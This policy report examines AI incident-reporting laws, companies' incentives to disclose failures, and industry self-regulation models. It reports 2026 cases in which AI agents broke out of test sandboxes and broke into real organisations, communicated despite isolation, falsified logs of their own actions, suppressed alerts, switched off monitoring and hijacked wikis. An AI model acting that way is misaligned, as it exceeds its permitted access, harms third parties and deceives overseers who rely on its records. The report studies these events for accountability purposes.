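California's SB 53 has required incident reports since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from January 2027. The two laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident". The text of SB 53, which the bill-tracking site GovBuddy reproduces, covers four kinds of event:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or injury.
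2. A catastrophic risk becomes real and causes harm. The law defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion of property, in a single incident.
3. The company loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Tests designed to provoke such deception do not count.

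The European Union's AI Act uses a broader term, "serious incident". It covers death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Companies with the most powerful general-purpose models must report these incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The Act sets no fixed deadline for these reports, but a voluntary code of practice gives companies two days to report disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death and 15 for most other harm.

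| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovering the incident | 72 hours after determining, or having good reason to believe, that it happened | "Without undue delay", or two to 15 days under the code |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more |
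| What the public sees | A yearly anonymised summary from January 2027 | A yearly anonymised summary for state leaders from January 2028 | No regular summary |

Both states also require a company to alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

New York's wording fixes a weakness in California's. A company in California might put off the reporting deadline by keeping its investigation open and never formally "discovering" an incident. DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that in New York, the 72 hours also start when the company learns enough to form a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. In either state, though, a company that doesn't look for incidents may have none to report.

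The definitions also leave out most of the failures of 2026. According to KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the July break-in at Hugging Face, both because the law covers only events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm and because it excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running.

The first reason rules out only three of the four kinds of event, because the fourth requires no death or injury. The second reason is also doubtful, because the law excludes tests designed to provoke deception, whereas OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack. If the models also deceived OpenAI, and this showed a materially greater risk of catastrophe, the company may have had to file a report. OpenAI told Bloomberg that it had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities, but the public cannot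 check whether it filed a report under SB 53, because these reports are exempt from public records requests.

California has not yet published an official summary of companies' incident reports. The state's page *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code* gives 1 January 2027 as the due date for the first summary and lists none as filed. Eleven months after SB 53 took effect, outsiders therefore did not know whether any company had reported an incident under it. They may not learn much from the summary either, because it must be anonymous and aggregated, and must leave out anything that would compromise a company's trade secrets or cybersecurity.

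### When honesty pays

*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell, 1994) proposes encouraging wrongdoers to report themselves by charging those who confess slightly less than they would expect to pay if they stayed silent. If the fine is $100 million and the chance of getting caught is 10%, silence costs $10 million on average, so an offender who can confess and pay just under $10 million will do so. The law deters the offence almost as well as before, because the expected cost has hardly changed, and the authorities do not have to investigate people who confess.

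In this model, the state sets the price of confessing. An AI company that confesses in public may also lose customers, and the state does not control that cost. Let *D* be the business a company loses when the public learns of an incident, *F* the fine for concealing it, and *R* any further loss if outsiders expose the concealment. If the chance of exposure is *p*, silence has an expected cost of *p × (D + F + R)*. Reporting costs *D* for certain. It therefore pays only if

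*p > D / (D + F + R)*

Suppose disclosing a failure would cost a company $50 million in lost business. If the company conceals the failure and is caught, it loses the same business and pays a $1 million fine. A company that cared only about money would report the failure only if the chance of discovery exceeded about 98% (50/51), so it would almost always stay silent. If being caught cost a further $500 million, because customers left and investors sued, the threshold would fall to about 9% (50/551).

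New York's higher fine for repeat violations would make little difference, since $3 million lowers the first figure only to about 94% (50/53). Europe's maximum fine, 3% of turnover, could matter much more. For a company with a turnover of $20 billion, it would be $600 million, which would lower the figure to about 8% (50/650) even without any further loss. But regulators seldom impose the maximum. If the law does not require a report, as with many near misses, the company cannot be fined for silence, so it has a financial reason to report only if it fears the additional damage from a cover-up.

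The incentive to be honest therefore depends mostly on the chance that an outsider will find out (*p*) and the trust the company would lose (*R*). The state fines are too small to matter much by themselves.

### How the break-ins of 2026 came to light

The main cases followed quite different routes to the public:

| Case | Who found it | When the company disclosed it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models at Hugging Face | Hugging Face, the victim | Ten days after the attack began |
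| Anthropic's first three cases | Anthropic, after OpenAI's disclosure | Six days after finding them, but over three months after some of the events |
| Anthropic's fourth case | Anthropic, after its first review missed it | The month after finding it, and at least seven months after the event |
| Meta's case | Irregular, an outside testing firm | The same day that the press reported it |

Hugging Face detected and stopped the attack by itself and announced the breach on 16 July, without knowing that the attackers were OpenAI's models. OpenAI made the connection days after the attack and told the public on 21 July. It acted quickly once it knew, but Hugging Face had already published an account, so there was a fair chance that someone else would trace the attack to OpenAI. OpenAI was candid, but its disclosure is weaker evidence for the fourth premise than one that nobody could have forced.

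OpenAI then gave outsiders unusual access. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another safety research organisation, spent six days at its offices instead of the planned two. OpenAI invited them back twice, first to answer questions raised by their first report and then to fill gaps in the data that they had pointed out in their second. They received about 1,300 transcripts of the models' work and more than 70,000 messages and files that the models had exchanged. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August.

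The investigation revealed that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart had found a way to communicate, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI had said in July that its models thought Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test, but METR concluded that they seemed more interested in learning how the test was scored. METR also found that the agents had researched ways to falsify the records of their own actions. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful falsifications, all of them small. A company that relies on such records to report a failure may misunderstand what its models did.

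But OpenAI decided what the researchers could investigate. It limited them to events between 26 June and 13 July, which excluded earlier incidents in training and a later compromise of OpenAI's own systems. They did not examine OpenAI's internal inquiry or its plans to fix the problem. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. METR says that, except where it notes otherwise, OpenAI removed nothing important to the report's conclusions. METR took no payment, though it used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

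METR also acknowledges that worry about discouraging companies from inviting researchers in after future incidents affected some of its drafting and editing decisions, though it stands by its conclusions. This disclosure makes the report more credible, but it also shows that access by invitation has the same weakness as an audit by a firm that hopes to be hired again. A prosecutor can demand answers without an invitation. Alabama subpoenaed OpenAI about the same attack, according to the Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

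Anthropic's disclosure is better evidence in the companies' favour. Two days after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic began to search 141,006 of its own test runs, and by the next day it had found three cases, the earliest from April, in which its models had broken into real organisations. It told the testing firm involved and tried to reach the three victims on 27 July, then published an account on 30 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the two victims it reached had not noticed anything. A company that cared only about money might have judged discovery unlikely and kept quiet.

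Timing probably made disclosure easier for Anthropic. OpenAI had already taken most of the bad publicity, so the second company to disclose had less to lose. If disclosure costs $5 million instead of $50 million, and the penalties for concealment stay the same, reporting is less expensive on average than concealment when the chance of discovery exceeds about 1% (5/506). Discovery had probably also become more likely, because security staff and journalists were now looking for similar cases. Anthropic might have disclosed the break-ins anyway, but it did not look for them until a rival's failure became public.

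Anthropic's first review was also incomplete. It left out a set of test sessions and so missed a fourth case, from January, which the company disclosed on 9 September. The Business Times' *Anthropic discloses fourth AI hacking incident missed in earlier review* reports that Anthropic has asked METR to investigate. METR is to have broad access, including to records from outside the period of the incidents and to employees, who may share confidential information. These terms are in some respects more generous than those OpenAI offered in July.

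Anthropic's explanation also changed. In July it said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, and stressed how they differed from OpenAI's. A month later it said they reflected two alignment problems as well as poor security. The models had explained away evidence that their targets were real, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the less flattering account, but a company that is the first to report its own failure also shapes how the public first understands it.

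Meta said it learned of the break-in when Irregular notified it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Meta Joins OpenAI and Anthropic in Reporting AI Exploit Incident*. Irregular had also run the tests in Anthropic's first three cases. The Information reported the break-in on 6 August, and Meta confirmed it later that day, according to Security Affairs' *Meta AI Model Hacked a Company During Testing*. Meta promised a full account once it had the facts. It may have been preparing to go public anyway, but this is hard to judge because the press report came first.

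The clearest example of silence came from OpenAI, weeks after its announcement about Hugging Face. In early September, Reuters reported that the company's agents had hijacked a German-language wiki and a number of other websites. According to The Business Times, OpenAI had chosen not to disclose this before Reuters reported it. The programmer Simon Willison later looked at similar edits on other wikis, some of which seem to have started in May. His "best guess" is that the same agents, or similar ones, were responsible for most of them (Willison, 2026). Outsiders could investigate these events without OpenAI's help because wikis, unlike most organisations' systems, keep a public history of every edit.

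None of these companies appears to have caught its own model during a break-in. The security expert Katie Moussouris told Fortune (2026) that she was surprised by how long they took to notice, and that they had not been monitoring the tests in real time. Anthropic says it monitored some high-risk tests as they ran, but generally only reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. The premise that failures come to light is therefore partly true, but several of these emerged late, and some only because a victim, a contractor or a journalist spoke first.

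There is better evidence that companies correct their failures. Anthropic paused its outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and restarted them only after asking its testing partners to adopt stricter rules. It also built a system for its internal tests that blocks a model's attempt to escape and alerts a person. OpenAI also added monitoring and paused some of its training. Both companies had strong reasons to act once the public knew. It is much harder to find out whether they correct failures that stay secret as thoroughly.

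The number of undisclosed cases is unknown. According to The Decoder, METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, though many incidents of misbehaviour do not involve a break-in. METR has urged companies to log such events systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. A company that has disclosed nothing may have safer models or may have looked less carefully.

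### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the break-in. He alleges that the company created a public nuisance and broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by failing to secure and monitor its tests. CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports that he called the attack the "predictable result" of a culture that put growth before safety, and one of 80 known incidents. According to the complaint, OpenAI had missed or ignored earlier signs that its agents were escaping, while assuring the public that its tests were under strict control.

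Bonta wants a court to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make the company give up any profits from the conduct. The Unfair Competition Law also allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. The maximum would be $200,000 if a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, but $2.5 billion if it counted one violation for each of a million misled users.

The complaint also challenges the fourth premise. It alleges that OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations" have left the true extent of the danger unknown, as quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that it has made an "extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem, including by publishing technical and independent reports. It also says the suit appears to single it out over a challenge that every major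 AI laboratory has identified. No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

Both sides can use the same documents as evidence. Bonta cites OpenAI's disclosure in October that agents inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and switch off monitoring, and research OpenAI published a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. If OpenAI had published neither, it would have been less transparent, and the state would have had less evidence against it.

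### Whether penalties discourage candour

A lawyer at another AI company might conclude from this that their own company should publish less. This is a serious objection to punishing companies for incidents, as the reporting model shows. The example so far included a fine only for concealment. If the company must also pay a $100 million penalty for the incident itself whenever the authorities learn of it, reporting costs $150 million and exposed concealment costs $651 million. The chance of discovery needed for reporting to be cheaper on average then rises from about 9% to about 23% (150/651).

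Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to reduce the penalty for those who report. If a company that comes forward pays $10 million instead of $100 million, reporting costs $60 million and the figure returns to about 9% (60/651). The objection is therefore a good argument against treating honest companies as harshly as secretive ones, but not against penalties for concealment, which make reporting more attractive.

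Even with a discount, the safest course for a careless company may be to avoid looking for failures, because companies have to report only what they discover. Anthropic created legal and reputational risks for itself by searching its 141,006 test runs. A law could counter this incentive by requiring companies to keep records and search them, and by letting inspectors check a sample.

Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew in the United States have been able to report unsafe events confidentially to the Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs the system and has no power to punish the people who report. It removes identifying details from the reports, publishes them and sends out safety alerts. The Federal Aviation Administration can fine people or suspend their licences, but it generally waives these penalties for those who report an unintentional violation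 within 10 days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents. A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents and can compel people to give evidence.

Keeping reports confidential can change a company's incentive to report as much as a large fine can. Suppose a confidential report costs an AI company only $100,000 in staff time, because its customers never hear about it. If outsiders later expose the incident, the company loses $50 million in business whether or not it reported, but it avoids a $1 million fine if it did. Reporting then saves money on average when the chance of discovery exceeds 10% ($100,000 / $1 million), compared with 98% when the report was public. SB 53 keeps reports out of the public record, and this stronger incentive to report is the best argument for doing so.

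When reports are confidential, other people learn less, and later. Anthropic began its search within two days of OpenAI's public announcement. A confidential report that appeared only in California's first yearly summary would have reached Anthropic more than five months later, probably without the useful details. A regulator could reduce the delay by promptly sending other companies an anonymous warning, as NASA does with airlines. Anonymity would be harder to preserve than in aviation, though, because there are only a handful of frontier AI companies, compared with many thousands of pilots.

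Forgiveness is also safer in aviation than in AI because a pilot who ignores a hazard may die in the crash, while an AI company would bear only part of the damage from a catastrophe. For this reason, leniency seems easier to justify for near misses and honest mistakes than for reckless conduct that has already injured someone.

### Why staff need protection

After an AI incident, most of the evidence is on the company's own computers, whereas plane crash investigators have the wreckage, radar data and flight recorders and do not depend on the airline's account. Hugging Face could raise the alarm because the attack hit its systems. When a model disables monitoring inside the company that built it, there may be no outside witness, and the public depends on the company or its staff to reveal what happened.

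Concealment can be risky even when each employee is unlikely to speak up. If 200 employees know about an incident and each has an independent 0.1% chance of revealing it, the chance that at least one will is about 18% (1 − 0.999²⁰⁰). If each person's chance is 0.2%, it is about 33%. Both figures are well above the 9% chance of exposure at which disclosure becomes cheaper than concealment in the example with a large penalty for exposed concealment, but far below the 98% in the example with only a $1 million fine.

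Companies have tried to discourage such disclosures. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign agreements not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI dropped the practice after Vox reported it, and said it had never taken anyone's shares.

SB 53 now bars frontier companies from silencing or punishing certain employees who warn the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager. Large companies must also offer an anonymous internal channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on what they have done about the complaint. Directors and senior executives must see these complaints at least once a quarter, except any that accuse them personally. If an employee shows that a warning contributed to their dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them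 anyway.

SB 53's whistleblower protections apply only to employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. A software engineer who comes across evidence of such a risk by chance would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law. Staff at outside testing firms are probably not covered either, although one such firm told Meta what its model had done. SB 53 also does not mention disclosures to journalists.

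The employee must also have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken SB 53 or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Hijacking a wiki would probably not meet that test. SB 53 would therefore have given little protection to a safety researcher who wanted to reveal it, and it would probably not have required OpenAI to report it.

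## How other industries have policed themselves

A company that writes its own safety rules can loosen them when they become expensive, and it can keep quiet about failures that nobody else has noticed. Self-regulation by an industry could in principle correct both problems. If a common body sets the rules, no member can change them alone just before a launch, and the body's inspectors may find problems that a company would rather not look for. Companies have a reason to create such a body, because a disaster at one of them can damage the whole industry's reputation.

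Companies that share a reputation are also tempted to free-ride, or enjoy a benefit while others pay for it. Suppose an industry has ten equal companies, and each can spend $10 million on safety to improve the industry's reputation by an amount worth $50 million. Each company's share of that benefit is $5 million, so if only one company pays, it ends up $5 million worse off while the other nine gain $5 million each. If all ten paid, each would end up $40 million better off, but a company that let the other nine pay would end up $45 million better off.

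A penalty of more than $5 million for not paying would solve the problem, and a smaller industry would too. With four equal companies, each would get back $12.5 million from its own spending, so it would pay without any penalty. In a larger industry, a company with 30% of the business would get back $15 million, so it would pay even if nobody else did.

Schemes that let any company join also risk attracting those that least deserve a good reputation, a problem called adverse selection. If customers and regulators cannot tell safe companies from dangerous ones, the dangerous ones gain most from joining because membership makes them look as safe as the others.

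### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. By 1990 only 14% of Americans had a favourable opinion of the chemical industry, down from 30% in 1980. The industry's main American trade association responded with a programme called Responsible Care, which its roughly 180 members all had to adopt. Jennifer Nash, who studied such codes, observed that trade associations have imposed them only in industries the public distrusts or considers inherently unsafe.

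Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes covering more than 100 management practices. The codes required companies to keep reducing waste, but did not specify by how much. Each company set its own targets and graded its own progress in a yearly report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the codes, but it never did.

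*Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) tested whether the programme reduced pollution. The study used the toxic emissions reports that federal law requires from factories, covering 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. Between 130 and 160 of the companies belonged to the programme, and they owned about a third of the facilities. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected from a facility of its size in the same line of business.

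Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the programme began, as adverse selection would predict. They also improved more slowly than those companies afterwards. The rest of the industry cut its emissions faster after 1990 than before, but members improved at about the same pace as before.

The evidence that membership in Responsible Care slowed companies' improvement is weaker than the evidence that membership didn't speed it up. When King and Lenox compared each company with its own past, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. But that comparison relies on companies that joined or left during the study, and there were few of them. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more carefully. The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the decade, so members were getting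 cleaner, though apparently not because of Responsible Care.

A larger study dealt more directly with the possibility that members differed from other companies before they joined. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, followed 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 companies from 1988 to 2001. They looked for reasons to join the programme that were unrelated to pollution at the plant being studied. An earlier draft gives the example of Dow Chemical, which might join because of political pressure on a plant in New Jersey. That pressure would not directly change what Dow does at a plant in Louisiana, so changes there are better evidence of what membership does.

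By this method, joining Responsible Care raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside it. Pollution at all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase cancelled more than three years of progress. The size of this effect is uncertain, because the draft, with its smaller sample, found no change in most of its tests and increases of 7% to 9% in others. The method also assumes that a company like Dow does not apply in Louisiana what it learns in New Jersey. None of these results supports the claim that the programme reduced pollution.

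The same two economists, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, found a much better result for accidents. *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents* (2013) estimated that membership prevented about three accidents a year per 100 plants, a 69% reduction. A different statistical method put the figure at 0.66, which would be a reduction of about 15% from the same starting rate. Even the smaller estimate implies savings of $180 million a year.

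The contrast may arise because an explosion wrecks the company's own plant and injures its own staff, whereas toxic emissions mostly harm the neighbours. Companies may have used the programme to learn how to avoid losses they already wanted to avoid. If so, an industry body can help AI companies prevent failures that would embarrass them or lose them customers, but it is less likely to make them pay for precautions that mainly protect outsiders.

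### What outside certification added

King and Lenox suggested that the programme lacked penalties applied by "informed outsiders". The association seemed to accept part of this criticism. In 2002 it announced that independent auditors would have to certify every member, with the first audits due by the end of 2007. King wrote in a Tuck School of Business web article, *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, that a federal government report credited his and Lenox's research with helping the programme achieve its promise.

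Later studies do not show much improvement. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) used data on 821 plants from 1996 to 2010 to compare members with other chemical plants before and after certification. It found no statistically discernible effect on emissions, on average. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic) covered 1,136 facilities over the same period and found no significant effect on accidents. Certification may still have had some benefit, but if so, it was too small or too uneven for the researchers to detect.

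The auditors' instructions may explain the result. According to a 2013 draft of the emissions study, the auditors checked whether a company had a proper system for setting, pursuing and reviewing its environmental goals, but did not hold it to any level of pollution. The draft also mentions two careful studies of ISO 14001, an international standard with similar audits, in which certified facilities cut their emissions more than others. Outside audits can therefore help, but not reliably when the company chooses the target. The White House accord of September 2026 has the same gap, because each company writes the standards for its own audit.

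Laws and regulations also covered 75% of the activities that Responsible Care required by 2002, up from 13% in 1988, so certification may have had little left to add.

### The nuclear industry's inspectors

In March 1979 a new reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The accident released little radiation, but it destroyed the reactor and turned much of the public against nuclear power. Operators concluded that another accident at any plant could close them all. Within nine months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, or INPO, and every company with an American nuclear plant joined. The political scientist Joseph Rees wrote about INPO in his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*.

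INPO's main tool is peer inspection. About every two years, a team that includes engineers and managers from other companies spends around two weeks at each plant. The team watches staff work, interviews them and compares what it sees with the best practice elsewhere. INPO then grades the plant and discusses the findings with its chief executive. The public does not see the grades, but at a yearly meeting INPO has shown chief executives how their plants compare. Executives may find it harder to explain away problems to people who run the same kind of plant than to a regulator.

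Poor grades can also cost operators money, because the mutual insurer they own considers INPO's ratings when setting premiums. The insurer also requires its customers to belong to INPO. Federal law ties the companies' finances together more closely. If an accident costs more than the operator's own liability insurance covers, every operator must contribute, up to about $160 million for each reactor it runs. Each company therefore has a direct financial interest in the others' safety, much as AI companies would under Trout's proposed mutual.

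Embarrassment and insurance were not always enough to make a plant's owner fix its problems. INPO criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years without success. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, shut the plant after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then sent the company a scathing assessment of its management, and its two top executives soon left. King and Lenox quote Rees's description of the NRC as a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". They report that INPO has twice chosen to show the NRC its findings about a plant, and that the NRC ordered a shutdown in one of those cases.

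Rees judged INPO highly successful, which is consistent with the fall in unplanned automatic shutdowns at the typical American reactor, from about seven in 1980 to fewer than two in 1990. But the NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, and all the operators joined INPO together, so there are no non-members to compare them with. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger cite this problem in their draft as a reason for studying chemicals instead. The evidence for INPO is a well-informed history, not the kind of statistical comparison of thousands of plants that provides the evidence against Responsible Care.

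INPO has also missed serious dangers. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio discovered that acid had eaten through nearly the full thickness of the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's inspectors nor the NRC's had noticed.

### FINRA and the law behind it

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, or FINRA, is a private body that polices more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. It writes rules, examines firms, and can fine, suspend or expel them. The firms pay for it through fees.

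FINRA avoids both problems that weakened Responsible Care, because Congress requires almost every firm that sells securities to the public to join. A bad firm cannot improve its reputation just by joining, since almost all its competitors have to join too. A firm that FINRA expels loses most of its business, whereas an expelled chemical company could have kept making chemicals.

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, also supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's rules, hears appeals against its penalties and can remove its officers. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not use a fast-track procedure to expel a firm before the SEC had a chance to review the decision. The court was concerned that a private body would otherwise exercise government power without a government official in charge.

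FINRA is closer to external oversight than to self-regulation as this report uses the terms, though it is sometimes described as the latter, because a brokerage firm cannot leave, rewrite the rules or dismiss the supervisor. Even so, neither FINRA nor the SEC stopped Bernard Madoff, whose brokerage firm was a FINRA member, before his fraud collapsed in 2008.

### Inspectors on the company's payroll

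A strong regulator does not help much if it depends on the company for information. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which must approve every American airliner, has long let manufacturers' employees do part of the checking on its behalf. The FAA has good reason to do this, since the people who design an aircraft understand it best and the agency could not afford to employ enough engineers to repeat all their work.

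Boeing's 737 MAX shows how self-policing can fail. Boeing added software that could push the aircraft's nose down based on a single sensor's reading. Faulty readings triggered it on two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, and the crashes killed 346 people. A US House committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond to the software in a 2012 simulator test and had considered the result catastrophic. Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf knew about the test but did not tell the agency.

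The committee also cited a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39% of the employees doing this work said they had felt undue pressure. Boeing had strong commercial reasons to hurry, since Airbus was already selling a competing aircraft and Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per plane if pilots needed simulator training. In 2020 Congress responded by giving the FAA a say in which employees do this work and making it illegal to interfere with them, but it did not end delegation.

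At Boeing, the checkers worked for the company but acted for a public agency, so this was not a case of an industry regulating itself. Having a regulator did not protect passengers when a relevant fact never left the company. The case bears on AI because any inspector of a frontier model will also rely heavily on the company's own staff, tests and computers.

Meta created the Oversight Board to review decisions about what users may post on Facebook and Instagram. Its members are meant to be independent of Meta, even though the company pays them. Two of them, Yoshino and Lemos (2026), report in *What AI Companies Can Learn from the Oversight Board* that the board has issued more than 200 binding decisions and more than 300 recommendations. By the board's own count, Meta has adopted about 75% of the recommendations at least in part. Yoshino and Lemos recommend that AI companies create similar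 bodies with irrevocable funding, fixed terms and published reasons for each decision.

This record is better than that of most voluntary arrangements, but the binding decisions only require Meta to restore or remove particular posts. On larger questions Meta can act alone, as it did in January 2025 when it announced the end of its American fact-checking programme. The board later criticised that change as hasty. An AI company might accept a similar body's ruling on how its chatbot answers a question but refuse to let that body delay a model's release.

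### What the successful schemes had

| Scheme | Who checks | What a bad performer can lose | Government authority behind it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | The company itself | Membership, in theory | None |
| Responsible Care with certification | Accredited outside auditors | Certification and membership | None |
| INPO | INPO and staff from other operators | Respect, cheaper insurance and, if the NRC acts, permission to run the plant | NRC |
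| FINRA | FINRA's examiners | The right to sell securities to the public | SEC |
| Boeing's delegated checks | Boeing employees acting for the FAA | Approval of the aircraft | FAA |
| Planned AI standards body | Auditors certified by the body | Not yet settled | None planned |

INPO and FINRA have inspectors who understand the work but do not report to the company they inspect. Both organisations cover their whole industry, and a government agency can step in when their own pressure fails. King's article lists similar features of effective programmes, including outside coercion, impartial checks and a forum for changing the rules. Boeing's checkers also had a government agency behind them, but they depended on Boeing for their careers. Independent auditors checked certified members of Responsible Care, but no agency could punish those members for missing the programme's goals.

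Shared fate seems to matter too, but it is not enough. Chemical companies shared a reputation after Bhopal, just as nuclear operators did after Three Mile Island. King and Lenox point out that a trade association can protect a reputation by changing what the public thinks instead of what the companies do. The nuclear operators were less able to do this because the NRC could see inside their plants.

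### The body that AI companies are planning

The AI companies' plan was at first closer to FINRA. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, called for a federal organisation to test the most powerful models before release, according to Taha's *AI Safety Fears Rise As OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Work On Self-Regulatory Body*. The Trump administration was considering a similar idea that month, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). A draft executive order then failed to win enough support within the administration.

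By September, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were planning to set up a standards body without the government, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026), which draws on reporting by The Information and others. The body would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and would certify outside auditors. The companies hoped to launch it by early 2027 but had not settled what it could do to a member that broke the rules.

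The plan would improve on self-governance in at least one way. Under the White House accord, a company can choose any auditor. If the companies shared a body that certified auditors, an auditor that approved a dangerous model could lose its work with every member, so it would have more reason to be strict. The members might also want strict audits, since a disaster at one would hurt the others.

Hassabis suggested that the industry would have to provide most of the money because the body would need excellent staff and a great deal of computing power, according to CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google working to create AI standards body*. FINRA is also funded by its industry, so this is not a fatal weakness. It becomes more serious if the members can also cut the budget, choose the chief executive and rewrite the rules with nobody to overrule them.

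Without a statute, the body's worst penalty would probably be expulsion. In the earlier example, a company gained $15 billion by releasing a risky model on time, so it would submit to the body only if expulsion cost it more than that. Membership alone is unlikely to be worth that much. It could be worth more if insurers refused to cover companies outside the body, as the nuclear operators' insurer does, or if governments and large customers refused to buy from those companies.

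The other difficulty is getting every company to join. Gold (2026), in *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body*, reported that Mark Zuckerberg had advised Trump against creating such a body. If Meta stays out, it can release models without the body's delays and still benefit from any trust the others build in the industry. Chinese developers would presumably stay out too. Having few leading companies helps, as in the example with four companies, but only if they lose little by being cautious. When one company can take most of a market by going first, it may lose more by waiting than it gains from the industry's reputation.

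AI companies already have a common body, the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023 and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It publishes guidance on testing, funds safety research, and has an agreement among members to share information about weaknesses and threats. This work resembles the part of Responsible Care that spread good practice. Unlike INPO, the forum does not inspect its members or punish them.

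The forum shows little sign of adverse selection. Its members scored far better than the other companies on Wang and colleagues' test of the 2023 White House commitments, though they are mostly larger and have more staff to write reports. This suggests that a new AI body is at greater risk of free-riding than of attracting the worst companies.

### Whether it would be a cartel

Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, a smaller Canadian AI company, publicly attacked the plan and accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepts that AI needs rules, but objects to his largest competitors writing them. He wants solutions to come from the public and government in consultation with industry (Karadeglia and Lord, 2026, *Silicon Valley shouldn't self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says*).

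A rule can help large companies even if it applies equally to everyone. Suppose the body requires tests that cost $50 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion, but 10% for one with $500 million. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) criticizes Anthropic's proposal to put outside evaluators permanently inside AI companies on these grounds. Anthropic would accept the evaluators voluntarily and ask governments to impose them on its competitors, which the newspaper calls a classic case of raising rivals' costs.

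Gomez also has an interest in the dispute. Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded, so strict common standards might require Cohere to change more than the leaders. His objection could still be right, but the body could address it without giving up on standards. It could run its most expensive tests only on models above a certain level of capability, charge members in proportion to their revenue, and give outsiders most of its board seats.

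The legal problem is harder, because the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids competitors from agreeing to restrain trade. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* distinguishes sharing information from coordinating releases or development. Sharing reports of incidents, attacks and weaknesses resembles the exchange of cybersecurity information, which federal agencies said in 2014 was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. An agreement on when to release models or how fast to develop them is much closer to what a cartel does, since it limits what customers can buy. A promise by every company to wait would therefore carry the most legal risk, though it is also the most valuable agreement in a race.

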